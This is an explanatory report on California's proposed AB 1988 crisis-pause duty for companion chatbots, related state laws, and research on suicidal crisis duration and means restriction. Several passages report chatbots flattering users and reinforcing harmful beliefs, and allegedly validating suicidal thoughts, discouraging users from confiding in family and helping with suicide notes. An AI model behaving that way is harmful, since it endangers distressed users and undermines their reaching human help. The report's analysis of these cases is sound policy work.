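# Crisis interruption pauses in AI chatbots: the proposed legal duty and the evidence on whether pausing reduces harm

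## Why a pause was proposed and what the law already required

A crisis interruption pause temporarily stops a chatbot from replying when a user appears to intend harm to themselves or someone else. During the pause, the user sees a supportive message and a way to reach human help. California's AB 1988, the PAUSE Act of 2026, is the main proposal to make such pauses compulsory. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced it in February 2026. It passed the Assembly, but a Senate hearing was cancelled and the bill had not advanced further by early July.

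The bill applies to companion chatbots, which California law defines as AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. Replika and Character.AI, which people use as friends or romantic partners, easily meet this definition. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also meet it, according to *AB 1988* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legal duties fall on the operator, which is the company or person that makes the chatbot available.

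### What separates a pause from other interruptions

GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a legislative tracking service's reprint of the bill, defines the pause as a "temporary suspension of conversational outputs" meant to disrupt the user's rumination and encourage the user to turn to human support. Rumination is repetitive, passive dwelling on one's distress and its causes. A "credible crisis expression" triggers the pause. This is a statement that, read in context, reasonably indicates intent or desire to harm oneself or others, and a keyword match alone does not qualify.

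Operators already interrupt conversations in other ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Measure | Usual trigger | What happens to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Time spent chatting | A notice appears and the user can carry on at once |
| Referral | A sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user sees a route to human help, and the chatbot can keep replying |
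| Refusal to answer | A request the chatbot should not fulfil | The chatbot declines that request but answers the next message |
| Crisis interruption pause | Under AB 1988, a second credible crisis expression within 72 hours | All replies stop for a time, and the account stays open |
| Human takeover | A decision that a person should step in | A person replaces the chatbot and the conversation continues |
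| Closed account | Usually a breach of the operator's rules | The user loses access |

AB 1988 requires a human moderator, who is the operator's employee or agent, to review the flagged exchange before the chatbot can resume replying. The moderator can do this without the user seeing, and does not have to write to or counsel the user.

A pause and a closed account differ less than the table suggests, because the moderator may choose to close a paused account. A user whose account is closed can also open another. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that OpenAI banned one user's account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, and that the company later discovered she had opened a second one. A person on pause could do the same, or use a different company's chatbot.

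### Why long conversations can go wrong

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using human feedback on its answers, and this second step rewards replies that please. The committee cites a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, in which AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than human answers did. A single sycophantic exchange left participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. It is plausible that sycophancy has a similar effect on someone in a suicidal crisis, but the study did not test this.

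Longer conversations should make the problem worse, because the model builds each reply on the conversation so far. Dohnány and colleagues (2025), whom the committee also quotes, describe a loop they call an "echo chamber of one", in which the chatbot's agreement strengthens a harmful belief, the user restates the belief with more conviction, and the restatement shapes the next reply. They don't estimate how many users this affects. Clinical reports are consistent with this mechanism. Psychiatrists have seen dozens of patients with delusions after extended chatbot use, but they have not said that the chatbots caused the illness.

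Many chatbots draw on earlier conversations, so the loop can continue from one day to the next. A user who logs off in despair may come back to a conversation that still reflects it.

Chatbots are also always available, whereas a friend on the phone at two in the morning eventually has to sleep. An MIT Media Lab study described by StateScoop linked heavier daily use to more loneliness and dependence, though lonely people may simply chat more. Users count constant availability and freedom from judgement among the main attractions. This complicates drafting a pause, because constant availability worries legislators but is also what a person with nobody else to talk to would miss most.

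A series of deaths led legislators to turn these worries into bills. The committee lists eleven cases from 2023 to 2025 in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged or contributed to self-harm. Ten of the users died by suicide, the youngest aged 13 and the oldest 48, and the committee ties six of the ten to ChatGPT. Seven other entries concern harm to others. The recurring allegations are that the chatbot validated suicidal thoughts, discouraged the user from confiding in family, helped with a suicide note, or kept talking as the user described final preparations. One lawsuit alleges a four-hour conversation just before the death, which is about the closest any listed case comes to the situation a pause is meant for. Most of these claims come from complaints and press reports, and at least one family has settled. The list cannot show how often chatbots do harm, how many distressed users they help,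 or whether a forced stop would have changed any of the outcomes.

### What California already required

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in 2024. At a press conference for an earlier California bill, she complained that the chatbot had never referred him to a suicide crisis line, StateScoop reported. That bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), became law in October 2025 and directly addresses her complaint.

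SB 243 prohibits an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. Under the protocol, if a user expresses suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from passive wishes to active planning), suicide or self-harm, the operator must show a notice referring the user to crisis services such as a hotline or text line. This covers adults as well as children. The operator must also publish the details of the protocol on its website.

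When an operator knew a user was a minor, SB 243 also required it to disclose that the user was talking to an AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

From 1 July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The office must publish the data. A count of notices will show how often the systems fired. It will not show how many people followed the link, or what became of them. (The office itself is on uncertain footing: the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026), a second staff analysis, points out that state law permits the office to exist but does not oblige the state to keep it.)

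Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator breaks the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 does not require a chatbot to stop the conversation after showing a crisis referral. The chatbot can continue as long as it follows its protocol, which the operator may write to include a stop. If a user expressed suicidal intent ten times in one evening and saw a referral each time, the operator would have met its duty to refer.

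California has since rewritten SB 243's rules on children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after the teenager Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hourly reminder, and adds a longer set that starts on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no start date of its own, so on California's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That seems to leave six months with neither the old reminder nor its replacement.

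Under California's statute, an operator faced with a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless the notice itself would risk serious harm to the child, or it can give the child a streamlined connection to a crisis line such as 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which takes calls, texts and chats. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that OpenAI supported the measure and that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets operators offer the crisis line connection instead.

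Adam's Law also turns off memory of past conversations by default and limits a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone. The time limits force some conversations to stop, but they apply regardless of what the child says, so describing a suicide plan ten minutes into a session does not trigger them.

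### Detection and referral across the states

Other states have passed similar laws. In *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven states with chatbot laws in June 2026. They judged the laws more alike than different, with a few duties owed to all users and more owed to minors. Hawaii had become the twelfth state by September. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve laws require operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to help. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force when they wrote. The other nine take effect in 2027, so there is little experience to learn from yet.

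The laws differ mostly in their details. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the crisis protocol to expressions of harm to others or imminent violence, which AB 1988 would also cover, and that Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Five states, including New York, require chatbots to remind users of all ages every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

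Crisis-line providers have pressed for these laws, arguing that referral saves lives. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that runs a crisis line for teenagers, cites a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* linking the launch of 988 to 11% fewer youth suicide deaths than projected. This is encouraging evidence for a national crisis line, but weaker evidence for a link in a chatbot, whose benefit depends on how many users follow it. A comparison with projections also cannot rule out other causes for the lower number of deaths.

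The enacted laws do not address stopping a conversation. Hanson finds that none of them sets a specific threshold for ending a chat, and lists this among the uncertainties operators face, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a 2026 article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon come closest. Tobey and colleagues report that all three require some form of escalation when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

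Legislators in at least two states considered going further. A 2025 New York bill would have required companies to block minors from chatbots for three days after an expression of self-harm, Pluribus News reported. The New York law now in force is one of only two among the twelve with no heightened protections for minors, so the lockout evidently did not become law.

As introduced, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) would have required operators to "immediately interrupt a conversation" consisting of suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent. The version passed in March 2026 dropped that phrase. Operators must instead refer the user to 988 and, if the user continues to express such thoughts, provide "additional intervention" that they design using clinical best practices and expertise. An operator might choose a pause as that intervention, but the law does not require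 one. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) still lists "crisis referral interruptions" among the enacted law's duties, which could mislead a compliance team.

### The case for AB 1988

AB 1988 would set the missing threshold. After a first credible crisis expression, the user would get a warning and a referral. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

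Pellerin argues that people in deep distress now turn to companion chatbots, which are not therapists and can mishandle a crisis and deepen a user's dependence. When someone signals that they may do harm, she writes, "every minute matters". A pause clearly interrupts the conversation and directs the person to trained professionals, so that software does not replace them.

The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, provides crisis services itself. In its letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection excerpts, it describes a gap between how people use these chatbots and what the chatbots can do. It cites the lawsuits, a 2025 Stanford study that found harmful responses to users with serious mental health conditions, and Brown University research that found chatbots fell short of clinical standards even when prompted to use established therapy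 techniques. It also says that in crisis work, timely human intervention can significantly reduce the risk of harm, "often within minutes". According to the Assembly Committee on Health, Didi Hirsch calls the bill focused and proportionate because the chatbot would stop only when crisis expressions persist or escalate.

The first half of that argument is stronger. If a chatbot is responding badly to a suicidal person, stopping it removes a source of harm, whatever else the pause does. How much harm it removes depends on how badly current models respond, and a 2025 study is already old for this technology. The second half relies on research about timely human intervention, which concerns people who reached a human. A pause stops the chatbot and gives the user a phone number, so the finding would apply only if a fair share of users called.

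The bill's findings imply that a pause can benefit even users who do not call for help. They describe suicidal moments as times of acute distress and narrowed thinking "rather than sustained or fixed intent", and assert that interrupting rumination and adding a pause can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. The findings attribute this to crisis counselling research but name no study, and no trial of such a pause in a chatbot appears to exist.

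## What California's AB 1988 would require, message by message

Pellerin changed the pause substantially when she amended her bill on 14 April 2026. The version she introduced on 13 February required the chatbot to detect a user's statement of crisis, offer support, and go silent for 20 minutes if the user repeated it. In the amended version, which the Assembly passed, a monitoring system run by the operator detects the crisis, and the chatbot stays silent until a human moderator has reviewed the conversation. Some summaries still describe the older text, including one from the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2026), which gives the length of the pause as 20 minutes.

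### From a 20-minute timer to a human decision

The table compares the two versions, using the amended bill that GovBuddy reprints.

| | February version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the crisis | The chatbot | The operator's monitoring system |
| First credible crisis expression | Supportive message, 988 details, and notice that a pause may follow | Similar message, plus a warning about the 72-hour rule and human review |
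| What starts the pause | The user repeats or escalates the statement, or makes another one later | A second credible crisis expression within 72 hours |
| How long the pause lasts | 20 minutes | Until a human moderator has reviewed the exchange and chosen a course of action |
| Published crisis policy | Not required | Required |
| Records | Expressions detected, pauses, and the existence of a stepped response | Expressions detected, pauses, and what the operator did about each pause |

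The February version's findings described companion chatbots as unsuitable for risk assessment, and it prohibited a chatbot from assessing a user's risk level. Yet it relied on the chatbot to recognise a credible crisis expression, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could do that without assessing risk. The April version puts the duty on the operator and prohibits only giving the user an assessment. The monitoring system will probably be an AI model too, but it can be separate from the chatbot, which may have been agreeing with the user throughout a long conversation.

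The definition of a credible crisis expression did not change. It covers desire as well as intent, so a user can meet it without having a plan or a time in mind. The Assembly Committee on Health reported that Pellerin had passed on feedback that the definition could be too broad, and the committee suggested refining it so that low-risk statements would not trigger pauses. She had not amended the bill again by early July.

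The April duties to warn and to pause begin only when the monitoring system detects something, and the bill sets no standard for how much the system must catch. An operator with a poor detector would owe its users fewer warnings and pauses than one with a good detector. A court might read some minimum quality into the duty to "implement a system", but the only explicit requirement is that detection use context and not keywords alone.

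### What the user would read

Under the April version, a first credible crisis expression leads to a warning, and the conversation can continue. The warning must appear immediately and must:

- tell the user that the operator has detected a credible crisis expression, and that a second one within 72 hours will stop the chatbot until a human moderator has reviewed them
- acknowledge the user's distress in nonjudgmental language
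- encourage the user to seek human support immediately
- convey that many people feel relief after a short conversation with a trained crisis counsellor
- convey that reaching out during the pause may help the user feel less alone and more grounded
- prominently display the call, text and chat options for 988, with direct links where feasible.

The line about reaching out "during the crisis interruption pause" looks like a drafting error, because no pause has begun at this point. An operator that followed it literally would describe the benefits of calling during a later pause, even though the user should call immediately.

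After a second expression within 72 hours, the chatbot must pause at once. The user sees a message that repeats the acknowledgement, the encouragement, the two statements about reaching out and the 988 options. The message must also explain that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination and reduce emotional intensity, and that it will last until a human moderator reviews the chat and decides what to do under the operator's policy. Because the chatbot is not allowed to generate conversational replies during the pause, the operator would in practice have to write this message in advance.

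Neither message has to tell the user how long the review might take or that the moderator may contact the authorities, although a user could find the second point in the operator's published policy.

In messages during a pause, an operator may not describe the pause as a punishment, violation or enforcement action. It also may not give the user a diagnosis, a label or an assessment of their risk. As written, these bans do not cover the earlier warning, where the user first learns that the chatbot may stop. An operator could call the coming pause a penalty in that warning without breaching this clause, though the duty to use nonjudgmental language might still prohibit that.

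The ban on calling the pause a punishment is also in tension with operators' current practices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using its services for suicide, self-harm or violence, and that the company may restrict or terminate access for violations. Under AB 1988, an operator could tell a user that the pause was not a punishment and still cancel the account soon afterward.

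In June, the CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, announced that it opposed the bill unless Pellerin amended it. The association objected that the bill mandates specific intervention language and could stop operators from adapting as clinical practice changes. This is partly overstated, because the bill prescribes what each message must convey but leaves the wording to the operator. The association is right that the content would be hard to change. If an operator's own testing showed that the sentence about other people's relief put users off calling, the operator would have to keep it until the legislature amended the law.

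### What the moderator decides and what the operator records

The moderator must review the credible crisis expression in context, choose a course of action under the operator's policy, and document the reasons before the operator may end the pause. The bill "does not dictate any particular outcome", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The moderator may suspend or cancel the account, notify appropriate contacts or authorities, let the chatbot resume, or take another action the policy allows.

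The bill is less clear about what the policy itself must contain. It calls for a policy "including, but not limited to," ending the pause, suspending or cancelling the account, and notifying contacts or authorities. The privacy committee treats these as actions that a policy may allow. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and clinical social workers, treats them as required parts of the policy in its analysis, *Companion Chatbots* (2026). On the board's reading, even a small operator that never intends to call the police would need a notification policy, although that policy might only set out when the operator will not notify anyone.

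Operators would have to record every credible crisis expression they detect, the duration and conditions of each pause, and any action they take in response. Each year from 1 January 2028, they would report this information for the previous calendar year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, leaving out anything that identifies a user.

These reports would be more useful than the count of referrals that SB 243 requires. The office could see how long moderators usually took and how often a pause ended in a closed account, because the reports would include the length of each pause and the action that followed. It could not tell what happened to the users. The moderator's written reasons might show which alarms were false, but operators do not have to include them in the report. Unlike SB 243, AB 1988 does not require the office to publish what it receives.

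The bill relies on SB 243's right to sue for enforcement, including the minimum of $1,000 per violation. It does not define what counts as one violation, so a warning that omits two required statements might count as one or two. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations expected negligible costs for the state health department and an "unknown but potentially significant" cost to the courts.

The right to sue would make pausing the legally safer choice once the system has flagged a message, even when the flag looks wrong. An operator would break the law if it detected two credible crisis expressions in an evening and let the chatbot carry on, but not if it paused someone who was joking, provided that a moderator reviewed the chat. Because the duties depend on detection, however, the operator could also reduce its risk of being sued by setting the system to flag fewer messages.

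### One timeline under both versions

Suppose a user makes a credible crisis expression at 22:00 on Monday and another at 21:00 on Wednesday, 47 hours later. In a second scenario, the next expression comes at 23:00 on Thursday instead, 73 hours after the first.

| Time of message | February version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:00 | Supportive message; the chat continues | Warning; the chat continues, and the 72 hours run until Thursday 22:00 |
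| Wednesday 21:00 | The chatbot stops until 21:20 | The chatbot stops until a moderator has made a decision |
| Variant: Thursday 23:00, with no Wednesday message | The chatbot stops until 23:20 | No pause; probably a new warning |

On Wednesday, the April pause could be shorter or much longer than 20 minutes. If a moderator decides at 21:05, it ends after five minutes. If nobody reviews the chat until 09:00 on Thursday, it lasts twelve hours. The bill sets no minimum or maximum length. The licensing board's staff asked Pellerin's office about this, the moderator's training, and the basis for choosing 72 hours.

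The February version is stricter in the Thursday variant because it has no time window. Any later credible crisis expression would trigger a pause, perhaps even months afterwards, although an operator might argue that the clause covers only a single conversation. Under the April version, a crisis message at 21:59 on Thursday would trigger a pause, but one at 22:01 would not. Any fixed window has a cutoff like this, and it would matter less if there were a known reason for choosing 72 hours.

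AB 1988 is unclear on whether the late message on Thursday starts a new 72-hour period. The bill requires a warning for "the first detected credible crisis expression" and a pause for a second one within 72 hours. The sensible reading is that Thursday's message counts as a new first expression, so the user gets another warning and the new period runs until Sunday at 23:00. But if "first" means the first ever, Thursday's message would trigger neither a warning nor a pause, and the operator would only have to provide the crisis referral that SB 243 already requires.

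It is also unclear whether the moderator's review resets the count. Suppose the moderator lets the chatbot resume on Wednesday night, and the user makes another credible crisis expression at 20:00 on Friday. That is 94 hours after Monday's message but only 47 hours after Wednesday's. The chatbot must stop immediately if Wednesday's message still counts, but if the review cleared it, the user gets a warning and can keep talking. This would matter most to people with long-lasting suicidal thoughts. Without a reset, someone who mentioned such thoughts every two days would face a pause each time. A drafter could fix both problems by stating when each 72-hour period begins and whether a review ends it.

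Under the April version, a user who sends two alarming messages within ten seconds might trigger the pause before reading the warning. The February version allowed a pause only after the chatbot had given its supportive message, but the April version has no such condition. The bill also doesn't explain when a restatement counts as a separate expression. If someone writes that they want to die and then adds that they mean it, an operator could reasonably count one expression or two.

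The scope of the pause is also uncertain. The bill would stop "the companion chatbot" from replying, but some operators offer thousands of characters under one account, so a user might switch to another character when one stops replying. The Assembly floor analysis, prepared by staff of the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the measure as suspending the user's account, which would prevent that. But the bill's definition mentions only the chatbot's outputs. Read literally, it would also let the user keep typing during the pause, and it does not specify whether anyone must respond if those messages become more alarming.

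### What the findings would need to show

The bill cites no study for its central finding that "introducing time-based pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity". The finding also fits the February version better, because that version used a 20-minute timer. When Pellerin replaced the timer with human review, she added the words "accompanied by human review" to another finding but left this one unchanged. Even if sound research supports it, that research may not apply to a pause whose length depends on how busy the moderators are.

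Together, the findings amount to a chain of claims that researchers could test separately:

1. **The crisis is often short.** If many crises last for days, a pause of minutes or hours will end too early for many users.
2. **Stopping the chatbot interrupts rumination.** A user might instead go on dwelling on the same thoughts in front of a silent screen, or switch to another chatbot.
3. **Interrupting rumination reduces distress.** The reduction would have to come soon enough to matter, and to outweigh any distress that the interruption itself causes.
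4. **Less distress means fewer impulsive acts.** Users may report feeling calmer without becoming any less likely to hurt themselves, so a study of mood alone cannot establish this.
5. **A pause leads more people to human help.** SB 243 already requires a referral, so the useful comparison is with users who see a referral and can keep chatting.

Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. For example, an experiment in which distraction calmed volunteers would support the claim about distress, but it would not show that a silent chatbot distracts anyone. Even if some of the claims are false, the bill could still help by silencing a chatbot that was making a user's crisis worse.

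### How the bill stalled

AB 1988 met almost no resistance in the Assembly. The privacy committee approved it 14–0 on 16 April, with one member not voting, and the health committee approved it 16–0 the following week. FastDemocracy's record of the bill shows that the Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file on 6 May. This file holds bills with significant costs until the committee can consider them together. The committee then approved the bill 15–0. LegiPlex's *Companion chatbots* (2026), another tracking page, dates that approval to 14 May and the bill's passage by the full Assembly to 21 May. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, lists only nine minutes of discussion in the privacy committee and one minute on the floor.

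The bill needed approval from two Senate committees, one for privacy and one for health, but it never got a hearing in the privacy committee. GovBuddy lists three cancellations, on 12, 22 and 26 June, all at the request of the bill's author. The second came very late. The Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection's *Agenda* (2026) for 22 June still listed AB 1988 as the fifth of twelve bills, and the CCIA had announced that its state policy director would testify that day.

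The entry for 26 June reads "Set, final hearing", which probably refers to the 29 June meeting of the Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection. AB 1988 is not among the 17 bills on that meeting's agenda. The committee's chair, Christopher Cabaldon, called it the last hearing of the cycle as he opened the meeting, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026).

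By 31 August, the Assembly was sending its final bills of the 2025–26 session to the governor (Sepulveda, 2026, *Assembly Daily Summary*). Unfinished bills in California do not carry over from one two-year session to the next. There is no sign of a late revival, so AB 1988 appears to have died in the Senate privacy committee without a vote. Supporters would have to introduce a new bill to try again.

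The only reason in the legislative record for the cancellations is Pellerin's request. Industry opposition or the unresolved concern about how to define a credible crisis expression may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence for either. The legislature was willing to regulate chatbots that year, since it passed Adam's Law. No senator voted against a crisis interruption pause, so the bill's failure is weak evidence about whether the Senate would accept one.

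## How long suicidal crises last and whether delay saves lives

The first claim behind a pause is that suicidal urges fade quickly, so a person who is delayed may no longer want to act. Researchers have tested this by asking survivors of suicide attempts how long they took to act, and by surveying people with suicidal thoughts several times a day on their phones. Others have counted deaths before and after the introduction of obstacles such as bridge barriers, but none of this research involved a chatbot.

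### How quickly people act after deciding

Simon and colleagues (2001) interviewed 153 people in Houston, aged 13 to 34, who had survived nearly lethal suicide attempts, and asked how much time had passed between the decision and the attempt. People who survive nearly lethal attempts probably resemble people who die by suicide more closely than other survivors do. According to *Duration of Suicidal Crises*, a page from Means Matter, a Harvard campaign to reduce suicidal people's access to lethal means, 24% said less than five minutes, 24% said 5 to 19 minutes, 23% said 20 minutes to an hour, 16% said two to eight hours, and 13% said a day or more. Just under half had acted in less time than the 20-minute pause in the February version of AB 1988.

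Attempts came even faster in Innsbruck, Austria. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 hospital patients within three days of an attempt. Almost half (47.6%) said they made the attempt within 10 minutes of their first thought of suicide in that crisis, and 74.4% said they made it within 10 minutes of deciding to. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

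Studies in India and Sri Lanka give similar numbers. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, reports a median of 30 minutes among people in India who had attempted suicide, with the middle half of answers running from 5 minutes to 2 hours. The quarter with the longest durations were more likely to have a mood disorder and to have seen a health professional recently. Means Matter also describes interviews with 268 hospital patients in Sri Lanka, just over half of whom had thought about the attempt for less than 30 minutes. Thirteen of the 268 later died, and more than half of those thirteen had also reported less than 30 minutes. Thirteen is a very small sample, but researchers rarely get to interview people who go on to die.

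All these figures rely on memory. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that patients may play down or exaggerate what they did, consciously or not, because surviving can feel like failing. People can also forget earlier suicidal thoughts, which would make the run-up to an attempt look shorter than it was. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* examines adolescents who report suicidal thoughts in phone surveys and later deny having had them.

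Even with perfect recall, these studies would measure only how quickly an attempt followed the decision, not how long the intent would have lasted if something had stopped the person. Someone who acted five minutes after deciding might, if stopped, have lost the intent in ten minutes or kept it for a week. The samples also leave out everyone who decided to attempt suicide and then didn't. The studies are therefore good evidence that any intervention has to arrive fast, but weak evidence that waiting works.

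### How suicidal thoughts rise and fall

Phone surveys come closer to showing how long suicidal crises last, because they also follow people who do not attempt suicide. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) studied 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. They followed the first group for 28 days. Participants rated their suicidal thoughts a few times a day. In both groups, more than a quarter of ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation, a large change within a few hours. Hopelessness and loneliness also fluctuated, but they only weakly predicted how a person's suicidal thoughts would change next.

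A study that collects ratings hours apart can miss a crisis that lasts 40 minutes. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding bursts of surveys 10 minutes apart. For 42 days, the study followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week, and it collected 20,255 responses. In each survey, participants separately rated their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so, on a scale from 0 to 10.

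Elevated states of suicidal desire or intent lasted one to three hours on average. Among people for whom such states were unusual, the median episode of intent lasted about 1.1 hours, and the middle half lasted from 13 minutes to 2.7 hours. Desire faded more slowly than intent. A person's current desire helped predict their later desire for about 20 hours, whereas current intent helped predict later intent for only two or three hours.

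Crises appeared shorter when the researchers surveyed participants more often. They estimated that episodes of severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours using only the widely spaced surveys, 1.4 hours using the closely spaced ones, and 2.8 hours using all the data. Any single figure for the length of a suicidal crisis therefore depends partly on how often people were surveyed.

These results have several limitations. Participants answered only 39% of surveys on average, and people may be least likely to answer when they feel worst. The Harvard Gazette (2023) reports that participants also saw regular reminders about 988 and other resources, so their suicidal thoughts subsided with help already on offer. Most importantly, the study did not measure suicidal behaviour, and Coppersmith and colleagues write in the preprint that nobody yet knows how these rapid changes relate to it. People who go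 on to attempt suicide might be those whose intent lasts longer than an hour or two.

### What this implies for 20 minutes and for 72 hours

By a rough calculation, if a 20-minute pause did nothing but make users wait, at least three-quarters of those in a severe state when it began would still be in one when it ended. The calculation uses one of the models that Coppersmith and colleagues fitted, which treats the chance of leaving a severe state as constant, however long the person has been in it. If severe suicidal desire lasts 2.8 hours on average, about 11% of severe spells would end during any given 20 minutes. With the shorter estimate of 1.4 hours, the figure is about 21%. Some of the users who left the severe state would only have dropped to a moderate level.

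Under the same assumptions, longer pauses would outlast many more severe spells. If nobody reviewed a chat until the next morning and the pause lasted twelve hours, only about 1% of severe spells would continue beyond it, although a new one could begin in the meantime. If a review ended the pause after five minutes, however, almost no one's state would have changed.

As far as the study shows, the people behind these estimates were not talking to a companion chatbot at the time. If a chatbot deepens a user's despair by agreeing with it, as the "echo chamber" account suggests, a crisis could last longer during a conversation. A pause would then let the crisis run its ordinary course, and the calculation above would understate the pause's value. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

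The 72-hour window in AB 1988 is about 25 times as long as the average severe spell, so two statements made 47 hours apart most likely come from separate crises. The window therefore mainly identifies people whose crises recur. That may be a good reason to have a human look at the conversation, but it has little to do with the bill's finding that suicidal moments are brief. A window meant to show that the same crisis was continuing would last a few hours, or at most the 20 or so over which suicidal desire at one time predicts desire later.

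Waiting for a second statement also delays the start of the pause. Most of the Innsbruck patients acted within 10 minutes of deciding. A user who announced a decision once and then acted that quickly would see AB 1988's warning, but the pause would not begin in time.

Coppersmith told the Harvard Gazette that more research was needed before anyone could make concrete recommendations, though a better understanding of the timescale might eventually show when to intervene.

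### Whether getting in the way prevents deaths

If suicidal crises pass, most people who are stopped once should survive. The best-known evidence is Richard Seiden's 1978 follow-up of 515 people who were stopped from attempting suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence against the belief that suicidal people who are stopped will kill themselves another way.

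This is weaker evidence that delay itself saves lives. Someone physically intervened, which may have led to treatment, family involvement or the discovery that a stranger cared. People who could be stopped may also have been less determined than those who could not. Most people who attempt suicide do not eventually die by it, but for some the crisis returns. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* found that suicides continued throughout the 37 years it followed patients after an attempt. It cites a common estimate that 10–15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by it.

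Barriers at bridges and other frequently used sites provide better evidence, because they obstruct an attempt without anyone having to talk to the person. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that suicides at sites with barriers or other preventive measures fell to about 9% of their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 4% to 21%). Where the only measure was to restrict access, the number of suicides at other sites of the same type hardly changed. For sites of other types, the estimate was a 19% increase, but the interval ran from a 10% decrease to a 58% increase, so some people may have gone there instead. Suicides by the same method fell by 23% overall, which would not have happened if everyone had gone to a similar site nearby.

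Handgun waiting periods are the closest legal parallel to a timed pause. They make a buyer wait before collecting a gun, partly to create a "cooling off" period. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that waits in US states range from 3 to 14 days, and that waits of 2 to 7 days appeared most effective at reducing gun deaths. These waits are much longer than 20 minutes, or even an episode of intent lasting an hour or two.

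States with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns, so a simple comparison between states would count the effect of lower ownership as an effect of the laws. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* therefore considers only studies that compare deaths before and after a law changed. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) made this comparison and found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 7–11%, or 22 to 35 deaths a year in an average state. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* repeats these figures in its review of prevention measures.

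A later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, is less encouraging. It estimated that from the fifth year after a waiting period took effect, gun suicides were 2% lower than they would otherwise have been. The 95% interval ran from a 9% decrease to a 6% increase, and the model gave a 71% probability that waiting periods reduced gun suicides. This result is consistent with both the 7% reduction found earlier and no effect. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, a statistical paper that uses Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour wait as a test case, cites a literature review that rated the evidence for fewer gun suicides as "moderate", which seems about right.

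A waiting period would likely have only a small effect even if delay works very well, because it does nothing for people who already own a gun and can prevent only the deaths that depend on a new purchase.

### Long planning and the meaning of "impulsive"

Many clinicians object that the picture of brief crises is misleading. *Suicide in Italy*, a forensic review, describes suicide as rarely sudden and usually the end of a long process that begins with intolerable pain and growing despair. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Anestis and colleagues found only a small link between impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour, and argued that suicide is too frightening and physically distressing to attempt without forethought. If they are right, a person who reports deciding in five minutes may have been preparing for months, and a short delay will change little.

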